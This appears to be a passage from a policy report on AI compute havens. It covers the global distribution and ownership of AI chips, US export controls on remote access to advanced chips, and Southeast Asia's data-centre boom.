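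Kazakhstan's leaders made the country less welcoming to cryptocurrency miners because mining was straining the electricity supply and bringing in little tax. No foreign government had to pay or threaten them. AI data centres also use a great deal of power and employ few people once running, so a compute haven could face the same complaints at home. Investors who remember Kazakhstan may doubt a new host's promises.

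### Why AI computing is harder to move

China's ban put every cryptocurrency miner in the country in the position of a customer barred by screening. The miners' migration is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary companies would respond to a few hours of paperwork. It is better evidence of how companies respond to losing access altogether, and it suggests that they will move within months if they can. But several differences would make moving harder for an AI developer.

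Cryptocurrency mining depends far more on cheap electricity than AI data centres do. Cambridge Judge Business School found that electricity accounts for over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, so a miner can gain a lot by moving to a country with cheaper power. The owner of an AI data centre has much more money tied up in chips, and usually gains more from switching them on sooner than from cheaper power.

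Cryptocurrency mining also requires far less initial capital than high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Mining machines can work separately with only a modest internet connection, so an owner can put a few in a warehouse and add more later. In China, covert miners kept operating by spreading their machines over many small sites, often with their own power supply. A developer training a frontier model cannot do this as easily, because it needs one large site, which takes much longer to build.

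Renting avoids that delay only if a data centre in an outside state has enough free chips. Otherwise a barred developer has to wait for new capacity, which takes about 22 months even in the fastest country in the Carnegie model. That would give governments that control chip supply time to notice the project and decide whether to let it have chips. The miners who left China needed no such permission, and many could ship their old machines to a new country.

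## Measurements of where frontier capacity sits and who owns it

A barred developer can use a compute haven only if the haven has enough advanced chips. Researchers have made rough counts of the world's AI chips by country and owner, and they agree that nearly three-quarters of AI computing is in the United States and that a few American companies own most of the chips. Less than a fifth of AI computing is outside the United States and China, but that is still far more than one large training run needs.

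### Computing by country

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the EU. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same shares, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of well-known AI models, and found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 that had at least 1% of the performance of the largest one at the time.

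This method finds only what somebody has made public. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's capacity, although they think the split between countries is about right. Chinese sites are especially hard to find, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in similar data as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production to track where AI computing power goes. In October 2026, the research group reported that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

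Customs records can reveal data centres that nobody has announced, but smuggling distorts them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two very different methods still produce almost the same estimate of the United States' share, so that estimate is probably not far wrong.

Counts of data centres are less useful for measuring frontier capacity because they treat a small server hall the same as a site with 200,000 AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

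An earlier Oxford census has a similar problem, as it did not show how many chips each place had and left out Google's own chips and clusters that companies did not offer to the public. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) listed the "cloud regions", or groups of linked data centres, where six American and Chinese companies rented out machines in October 2023. Of 187 regions, 101 offered Nvidia's AI chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the best chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. A later census found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

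Many countries can train some kind of model, but very few have a large cluster. All the publicly known major AI data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

For a barred developer, the size of these clusters matters more than national shares. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the US reporting threshold set in 2023, takes roughly 30,000 H100s for three months, which is less than 0.2% of that total. The 18% outside the United States and China could support about a hundred such runs at once if the chips were in suitable clusters.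 But leading developers now use much more computing power. The largest known system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, and the performance of the leading systems has doubled about every nine months.

States' shares of the world's computing power can also change quickly. If the total triples in a year, which is slightly slower than its recent growth, two-thirds of the computing power at the end of the year is new. A state that began with none and received a tenth of the new computing power would finish with almost 7% of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's AI computing at 21 gigawatts by 2031, while a few very large projects planned outside the United States, Europe and China add up to almost 24. Some may never open, but a few would be enough to create frontier capacity in new places.

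### Computing by owner

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of that came from chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

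Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from financial reports, and divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports. The method has several gaps, many of which Epoch AI describes in *AI Chip Owners*. It counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which may be months before they are running. It does not show where the chips are, and it credits some jointly owned data centres to a single company.

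The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to 8% or 9%. Computing rented abroad is harder to estimate but matters more for customer screening.

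The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, and Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, around a third of the world total. Epoch AI therefore thinks most AI computing probably goes to other uses. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show. A screening regime would therefore have to cover many more data centres than those that serve the best-known developers.

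### Site, owner and chip supplier

A government can try to control a data centre through the land it stands on, the company that runs it or the companies that supply its chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, uses the same three levels to describe how much control a country has over its computing.

The host country has the most direct power over a data centre, because its officials can enter the building or cut off the electricity. A host outside the screening regime has this power too but has not agreed to use it for screening. The company's home country may still be able to act, since international law allows a state to regulate its nationals abroad, including companies.

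Suppose Kenya stays out of a screening regime and Microsoft runs a data centre there. The CLOUD Act already lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, and Congress could use the same principle to make Microsoft identify the Kenyan site's largest customers and refuse those on a blacklist. Microsoft would have a strong reason to obey, because its headquarters and much of its business are in the United States. If a Kenyan company with no American business owned and ran the site instead, an American order would have little effect, and the United States could only press the Kenyan government or try to stop the company from getting more chips.

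Control through the owner also has limits. If the United States required Microsoft to reveal its customers' names, Kenya could forbid the disclosure, and the company would have to break one country's law. Microsoft could also sell the site to a local company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) argues more generally that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to give a government control.

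In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much computing in other countries the US government might reach through American companies. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total, and looked for the company that ran each project or provided its cloud services.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
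|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs are much larger and account for almost half of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment is three-quarters. That is probably too high, since a project by Microsoft or Amazon gets more publicity than one by a small local company. The researchers finished collecting data in 2024 and used investment as a rough proxy for computing power.

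American law might reach all computing capacity in the United States and about half of the capacity in other countries. Much of the rest belongs to local companies or unidentified owners, and these are the sites that would interest a barred customer.

Even locally owned data centres depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and memory that comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Because of this dependence, supplier countries can use export law to regulate data centres that their own companies don't own.

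### Whether distance protects against havens

Data centres need to be near their users, which is another reason to doubt that computing will move to havens. Distance adds latency, the delay between sending a request over a network and receiving a reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a user 10,000 kilometres from a data centre waits at least a tenth of a second for a reply.

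Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that such delays can spoil voice assistants, so companies prefer to run them on machines close to their users. There were only ten interviews, and the paper gives no measurements. A tenth of a second would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer, or an AI agent that works for hours.

The developer's distance from the data centre matters even less in training. The chips have to be close to one another, but the developer can be on another continent because it sends the training data once and collects the finished model at the end. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending 100 terabytes of data would take about 22 hours. Retrieving a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at two bytes each, would take about half an hour.

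The interviewees said that developers outside the United States could usually run their training in American data centres with little loss of performance. They saw this as one reason the most powerful chips stayed concentrated in the United States. A developer could likewise run its training in a state that stayed out of customer screening.

Heyes (2026) argues in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* that very large data centres also need fast connections to the main fibre routes, and that a remote site may need new cables. These connections add to the cost of building in some countries, but they do not require the data centre to be near its users.

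Latency might become a problem once a developer wanted to offer its model to the public. The developer could copy the model to data centres near its users, but if those were in screening states, the governments there could then check the developer.

Distance could eventually matter less within training too. Pilz and colleagues expect that local power shortages may lead companies to spread a training run over several locations. If this worked well between countries, several small havens could together train a model that none could train alone.

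### Who can pay for a frontier site

Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. At the same ratio, the hardware for a gigawatt site would cost about $23 billion. If computer equipment makes up 80% of the initial investment, as in the Carnegie paper, the whole site would cost around $29 billion. This estimate is rough because it relies on one site and on chips that are no longer the newest.

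The biggest American technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A one-gigawatt site would cost about 4% of that. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing for the year. Few others can spend this much year after year, so the need for capital helps limit the most advanced training to a few companies.

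Heyes argues that only a few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Meta and Oracle, can afford hyperscale data centres without state ownership. But the brief defines hyperscale as starting at 10 megawatts, with costs from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion, and many other companies could raise that much. The list also omits Google, which owns more AI computing than anyone else.

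Companies and governments worldwide were due to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, with about $330 billion of that coming from outside the biggest American companies. That $330 billion would pay for 11 one-gigawatt sites, although it is split among many buyers. A state investment fund with $500 billion could build one such site with about 6% of its assets, and might accept a low return for political reasons. The money can also come from outside the host country. Heyes notes that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, plans to build a supercomputer in India.

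Smaller cloud companies can also pay for large clusters if they have a customer. CoreWeave, for instance, rents computing power to OpenAI. Owners can borrow against their data centres or share the cost with outside investors. A barred developer with enough money could help a local company raise a loan by signing a long contract. But lenders would worry that foreign governments might cut off the chip supply, and would probably charge more or refuse to lend.

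Many more buyers can afford smaller clusters. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the 30,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1 billion, and newer chips do more work for the same money. The cost of a gigawatt site is a good reason to expect few rivals to the largest developers, but a determined government or a rich company could still afford to train a model that a screening regime was meant to cover.

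### If the United States stays out

The United States never joined the automatic exchange of bank data, and it might also stay out of an international screening regime. The table shows how much of the world's AI computing the regime would then miss if every other country joined, and if every other country except China joined.

| Countries outside the regime | Uncovered if members screen every site on their territory | Uncovered if members exempt American-run sites |
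|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 85% |
| United States and China | 82% | about 91% |

The first column uses Epoch AI's shares by country. The second assumes that American companies run 48% of the computing in member states, which was their share of investment in Richardson and colleagues' data. Members could legally screen those sites without American consent, but the United States might demand an exemption, as it did for the global minimum tax. Under the same assumption, if the United States alone adopted screening and applied it to its companies' sites abroad, it would cover about 85% of the world's AI computing.

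The regime would miss an even larger share of frontier development, because all five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates belong to American companies. They would not have to move to avoid the rules, since most of the computing power they need is already in the United States.

A state that stays out of an agreement can still screen customers. The United States could check them under its own law and share only the information it chose to, as it does with bank data. It would also probably keep restricting Chinese developers. An American refusal to join would therefore help developers that the US government trusts but other governments do not more than it would help Chinese ones.

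The remaining members would also find it hard to use chip supply as a threat. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control essential parts of chip production, but 72% of the computing power goes to the United States. They could hardly refuse to supply their main market, and without American help they would struggle to set conditions on Nvidia's sales to anyone else.

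## Export law: how chip suppliers reach states that do not join

If a state stays out of a screening regime, its data centres may still have to check their customers, because the country that supplies the chips can make the checks a condition of supply. The United States now does something close to this. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence for advanced chips that they use to serve large Chinese customers, regardless of the host country's law.

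### How US law follows a chip

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a controlled chip may need a licence for its first export, for any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and for its transfer to a new user or purpose within the same foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, grants the licences.

The regulations also cover chips that have never been in the United States. The "foreign direct product rule" applies American law to a chip if its manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a data centre in Malaysia buys the server and later resells it locally. The United States can require a licence for both the shipment to Malaysia and the resale, even if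 neither the chip nor the server ever entered the United States.

Until recently, US export controls did not cover renting out a chip's computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, so a customer abroad receives no controlled goods. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could still have made limits on renting a condition of its chip licences, but had not done so.

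### From Chinese buyers to Chinese renters

The United States first restricted who could own the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, made the licence requirement depend on ownership as well as location. Advanced chips needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

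The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by requiring licences worldwide and sorting countries into three tiers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* explains that the United States and 18 allies had the easiest access, while 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau were in the bottom tier. All other countries faced caps. The White House put the basic cap at about 50,000 of the best chips then available per country. Trusted cloud companies could exceed it, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside the top tier. These limits would have kept any compute haven small, whether or not its government screened customers.

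The rule never took effect in practice because the Trump administration, after protests from industry and allied governments, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. This accidentally weakened the 2023 licence requirement too. The Diffusion Rule had moved most of that requirement into its own worldwide one, so some exporters concluded that both had lapsed. Asia Times reports that Chinese technology companies bought banned chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia for about a year. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. It let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice" and did nothing about renting.

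### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought the remote rental of advanced chips under export control. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). Officials decide each application on its merits.

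A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold, as do about 330 of the newer B200 chips, at roughly 36,000 TPP each. The table compares the threshold with two rentals that Tan describes and with the training run that the 2023 US order would have made developers report. It assumes that all the Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, perform like the B200.

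| Computing capacity | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia (2,300 Blackwell chips) | 83 million | 7 |
| 30,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ operations in three months | 475 million | 40 |
| Tencent's rental from a Japanese provider (15,000 B200s) | 540 million | 45 |

The threshold is low for a rule about frontier AI, since 760 H100s would need about ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large job by dividing it. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. But a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any provider needing a licence. Those chips would be of little use for a single frontier run, which needs its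 chips close together, though they would be enough for many smaller jobs.

To comply, a data centre has to find out who its customers are, trace their owners up to the ultimate parent company, and add up how much computing the Chinese ones use. Egan and Heim proposed much the same ownership checks. An operator can't avoid these checks by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. The duty also continues after the chips are delivered. If a Thai data centre buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later rents them all to a Chinese game company, it then needs a licence.

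Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a short time because, according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years. An operator that fails to get a licence may have to break a contract or lose its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, so some operators may also worry about those.

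The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The same chips can also train language models, so a provider that relies on the exemption would need some way to tell the two uses apart, such as the power and network measurements that Heim and colleagues suggest.

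A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customers will be. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, the passing of chips to a user or country that export law forbids. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

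This exemption may matter as much as the licences. If a Malaysian company and Microsoft built identical data centres, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for US approval. Delay is so expensive in the Carnegie model that even a few months could decide who builds. The rule may therefore increase the share of computing in these countries that American companies own and that American law could reach through them.

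### Penalties for states that "tolerate evasion"

BIS also warns that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for their chips, or lowering their status in the US export-control system. It could also temporarily ban exports to companies involved in evasion or put them on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods.

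Import restrictions would make staying out far more expensive. A country that sells furniture, clothes and electronics to the United States could lose much more from a tariff than from a shortage of chips. In the earlier example, the last haven could earn 100 from barred customers and stood to lose 500 in chip supply if punished. With a 10% chance of punishment, its expected loss was 50, so it stayed out. If it also stood to lose 600 in other trade, its expected loss would rise to 110, more than it could earn by staying out.

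However, the government only promises to "consider" these measures, so an official would have to decide each time whether to punish a country that might be a friend or military partner. FATCA, the law that made foreign banks report their American customers, gave officials no such choice about its penalty. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. Without that evidence, a listed government may struggle to work out how to get off the list.

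### What the rule does not screen for

The remote-access control depends on who owns the customer, not on how the customer uses the chips. A Chinese insurer that rents 800 H100s to calculate premiums counts as a significant user, while an Indian or Emirati company could rent 100,000 to train a dangerous model without triggering the control. Nobody has to report the purpose of a training run or the developer's security precautions. The rule may stop a state from becoming a haven for Chinese companies, but it would do little to stop developers from elsewhere from avoiding safety rules there.

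The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, even if a foreign company owns it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) confirms that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to rent in America instead. The United States could then become a haven under the definition used here.

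American officials might not much mind Chinese companies renting computing power from American cloud providers. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from these providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suggests that this could give the agencies insight into Chinese AI development that they would lose if the customers went elsewhere. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries to avoid this surveillance.

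The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by redefining "export" to include remote use of a chip. BIS could then require licences for rentals at home and abroad, and seek civil or criminal penalties against providers that did not comply. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current version was still pending in early December.

### Chips in return for membership

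A host government can't exempt its data centres from the new rule by adopting its own customer screening. If Malaysia passed a strong screening law, its companies would still need licences, at least until the United States changed the list. Several proposals would reward such a government by making access to chips depend on whether a state takes part in a common regime.

The most detailed proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack and colleagues, is for an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each state to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The model comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well states oversee their airlines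 and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from states that fall short.

Certifying states saves the organisation from inspecting every data centre and makes governments responsible for weak enforcement at home. The import ban would work somewhat like port inspection of ships, because it would affect a haven's customers when they try to sell abroad. But officials would have trouble telling whether a car or a drug was designed with AI from an uncertified country. The chip restriction is easier to apply because a few companies supply nearly all the chips.

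In Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition*, the source of the data-centre cost model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition of democracies whose members would share access to advanced computing. Such states would find it easier to trust one another's courts and inspectors. The drawback for customer screening is that an undemocratic state could not earn full membership by screening well. The United Arab Emirates, which ranked first in the paper's investment model, is the kind of host it would be most useful to include in a screening regime.

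The Diffusion Rule contained a small version of the same bargain. A middle-tier government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could raise its country's cap from about 50,000 chips to 100,000. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months after the Biden administration issued it, before anyone could find out whether the higher cap was enough to persuade governments to align.

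The United States could offer a similar exchange without a treaty by writing screening into chip licences. The licences it has begun to grant for some sales to China already require this on paper. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the buyer must identify later users, limit resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could put the same conditions in licences for Malaysia or Brazil, then waive the licence requirement for countries whose own authorities enforced equivalent checks. Joining would then spare a country the licensing delay on every shipment, a delay that investors care about a great deal.

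### Whether the United States can enforce it

Many chips got past earlier export controls. Nanos and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on chip supply, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If the power per chip is the same as at Colossus, a supercomputer in Tennessee, that would be about a million chips. This is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, though newer chips do more work per watt.

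Some of the SemiAnalysis evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average between $350,000 and $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it consisted of eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

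They also believe that the United States itself is the largest source of diverted chips. If they are right, licences for shipments to five other countries do not cover that source.

Rentals should be easier to police than smuggling in one respect, because the data centre stays in place and has a contract with its customer. But BIS would have to assess ownership records from many countries, and Tan notes that US government auditors have found the agency already stretched by checking hardware exports. Most of the work will therefore fall on providers, which have little reason to scrutinise paying customers closely.

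Even so, the rule had some effect before BIS punished anyone under it. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Suppliers and lenders seem to be avoiding deals that might later look like violations. They could become less cautious if several months pass without a penalty, or if licences prove easy to get.

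### Whether the policy will last

American policy has changed direction too often for a host to plan around it. In three years the United States restricted Chinese subsidiaries, announced worldwide caps, abandoned them, left the status of the older rule unclear for a year, and then extended controls to chip rentals. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for China in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. A Chinese company might now get permission to buy chips for use in China while its provider in Thailand is still waiting for permission to rent chips to it.

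These reversals weaken the threat to outside states. A government that expects the next administration to drop the rule may wait, especially if its data centres have enough chips for a few years. A government that spends money and political effort on enforcement may find that Washington has traded the rule away in talks with Beijing.

In 2025 the United States extended some of its export controls to subsidiaries in which blacklisted Chinese companies held a majority. China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Tan therefore argues that the United States can use cloud controls as leverage only once, and warns that using them too early would give up later bargaining power for a small gain. This argument assumes that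 threatening the controls is worth more than imposing them, which becomes less true as Chinese companies train more large models on rented chips.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

A host could escape American conditions by buying from a supplier that does not impose them, and China is the only realistic candidate. China currently has few chips to export because Huawei produces far less than Nvidia and the Chinese government has told its own technology companies to use more domestic chips. Tan describes the near-term shortage as severe.

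Huawei's output is small compared with the whole market, but its exports could still equip a single haven. Suppose Nvidia's chips for 2026 were equivalent to 10 million H100s, which is probably too low, and Huawei's were equivalent to 4% of that, the upper limit of Epoch AI's forecast. If Huawei exported a tenth of its chips, equivalent to 40,000 H100s, they would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in one cluster. The Chinese government could decide to supply one friendly country for political reasons, even while Chinese companies were short of chips. Chinese developers would gain little from this, though, since the same chips would serve them just as well at home.

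US law also tries to limit this alternative. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules because the chips were probably designed or made with US technology. The November rule makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to use advanced factories such as TSMC's. These factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that need licences. A host that hoped to design its own chips and have TSMC make them would therefore still face US export controls.

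Export controls depend on buyers having no good alternative to American chips, but over several years they may strengthen one. If checks make American chips slow and troublesome to buy, data centres abroad have more reason to accept Chinese ones, and Huawei has more reason to expand. Tan notes that forecasters expect the Southeast Asian market for shared data-centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so a supplier that won customers there would benefit from that growth. The threat of withholding chips is probably at its strongest now, so a regime that relies on it would do better to sign up hosts soon than to wait for a crisis.

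### Resentment of one country's law

Host governments have reasons to object even if they share the concern about Chinese AI. The United States is telling companies on their territory which foreigners they may serve, and favouring American companies in the process. The hosts lose customers, and their relations with China suffer. Chip controls under President Biden had already angered allies as well as rivals, and Tan expects controls on renting to increase the friction, above all in Southeast Asia.

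A host government's resentment of the export rule matters because the United States needs that government's help with enforcement. BIS can stop future shipments, but only local police can search a warehouse without the owner's consent, and the host's company registry may hold the best evidence of who owns a customer. A government that considers the rule an intrusion can formally comply while investigating violations slowly.

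Hosts would probably give more of this help to a regime they had helped to design, and such a regime could screen for dangerous uses as well as nationality. The chip supply that makes the American rule effective could also support this regime, but only if the United States agreed to use it to enforce standards that other countries had helped to write.

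## Southeast Asia: hosting Chinese customers under US pressure

Malaysia and its neighbours are the closest thing so far to compute havens. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips rented them there, and none of the host governments appears to have made providers check who those customers were. But the renting was legal under both American and local law, and much of what drew data centres to the region was unrelated to China. The United States changed its rules in November 2026, and the day before the new rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply.

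### Why data centres went to Johor

Singapore has long been the region's main data-centre hub, but it is small and imports water and power (Fortune, 2025). From 2019 to 2022 its government paused approvals of large new data centres. Investors turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, according to AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors Asian economies. Johor now has about 80% of Malaysia's working capacity.

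A data centre in Johor can use Singapore's undersea cables while paying less for land, construction and electricity. AMRO also mentions Malaysia's spare generating capacity, plentiful rain for cooling and low earthquake risk. The national government offered tax incentives, and officials sped up permits, according to the newsletter article *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*. A market analyst quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* says that Johor built more than 900 megawatts in about three years, while Singapore took 12 to 14 years to build that much. That speed would attract any owner, since in the Carnegie model a year's delay costs more than paying twice as much for electricity.

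Southeast Asia welcomed both American and Chinese companies. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, counts this neutrality as part of the region's appeal. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, set aside $350 million for data centres there, while Microsoft planned to spend $2.2 billion and Oracle $6.5 billion. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) gave three reasons why Chinese companies liked Malaysia, of which only the last depends on US export controls: its stable relations with China, its cheap electricity, and chips they could not get at home.

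Thailand and Indonesia grew for similar reasons. The research firm DC Byte credits available land, better infrastructure and "more permissive policy environments", according to w.media's *Southeast Asia has overtaken Northeast Asia, ANZ in data center growth* (2026). "Permissive" may only mean that planning permission is easier to get there than in Singapore. Local demand is growing too. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* reports that Alibaba's cloud company opened a second Thai data centre in 2025, citing demand for generative AI and customers in industries such as financial technology. Some Chinese-run capacity in the region therefore serves local businesses rather than developers in China.

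### What the boom is worth to Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the country approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), 35% of all the investment it approved.

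The minister responsible put the number of data centres in Malaysia at 117 and their maximum power demand at 23,500 megawatts, but much of this capacity does not exist yet. AMRO estimates that Malaysia had about 1,000 megawatts of working capacity in 2025 and will have at most 4,000 by 2029. Part of the gap comes from operators reserving far more electricity than they need. A former manager of one project told Mustaffa that operators do this to lock in the price, because the profit can exceed the penalty for not using the power. The manager thought operators had reserved half of this power for Chinese clients.

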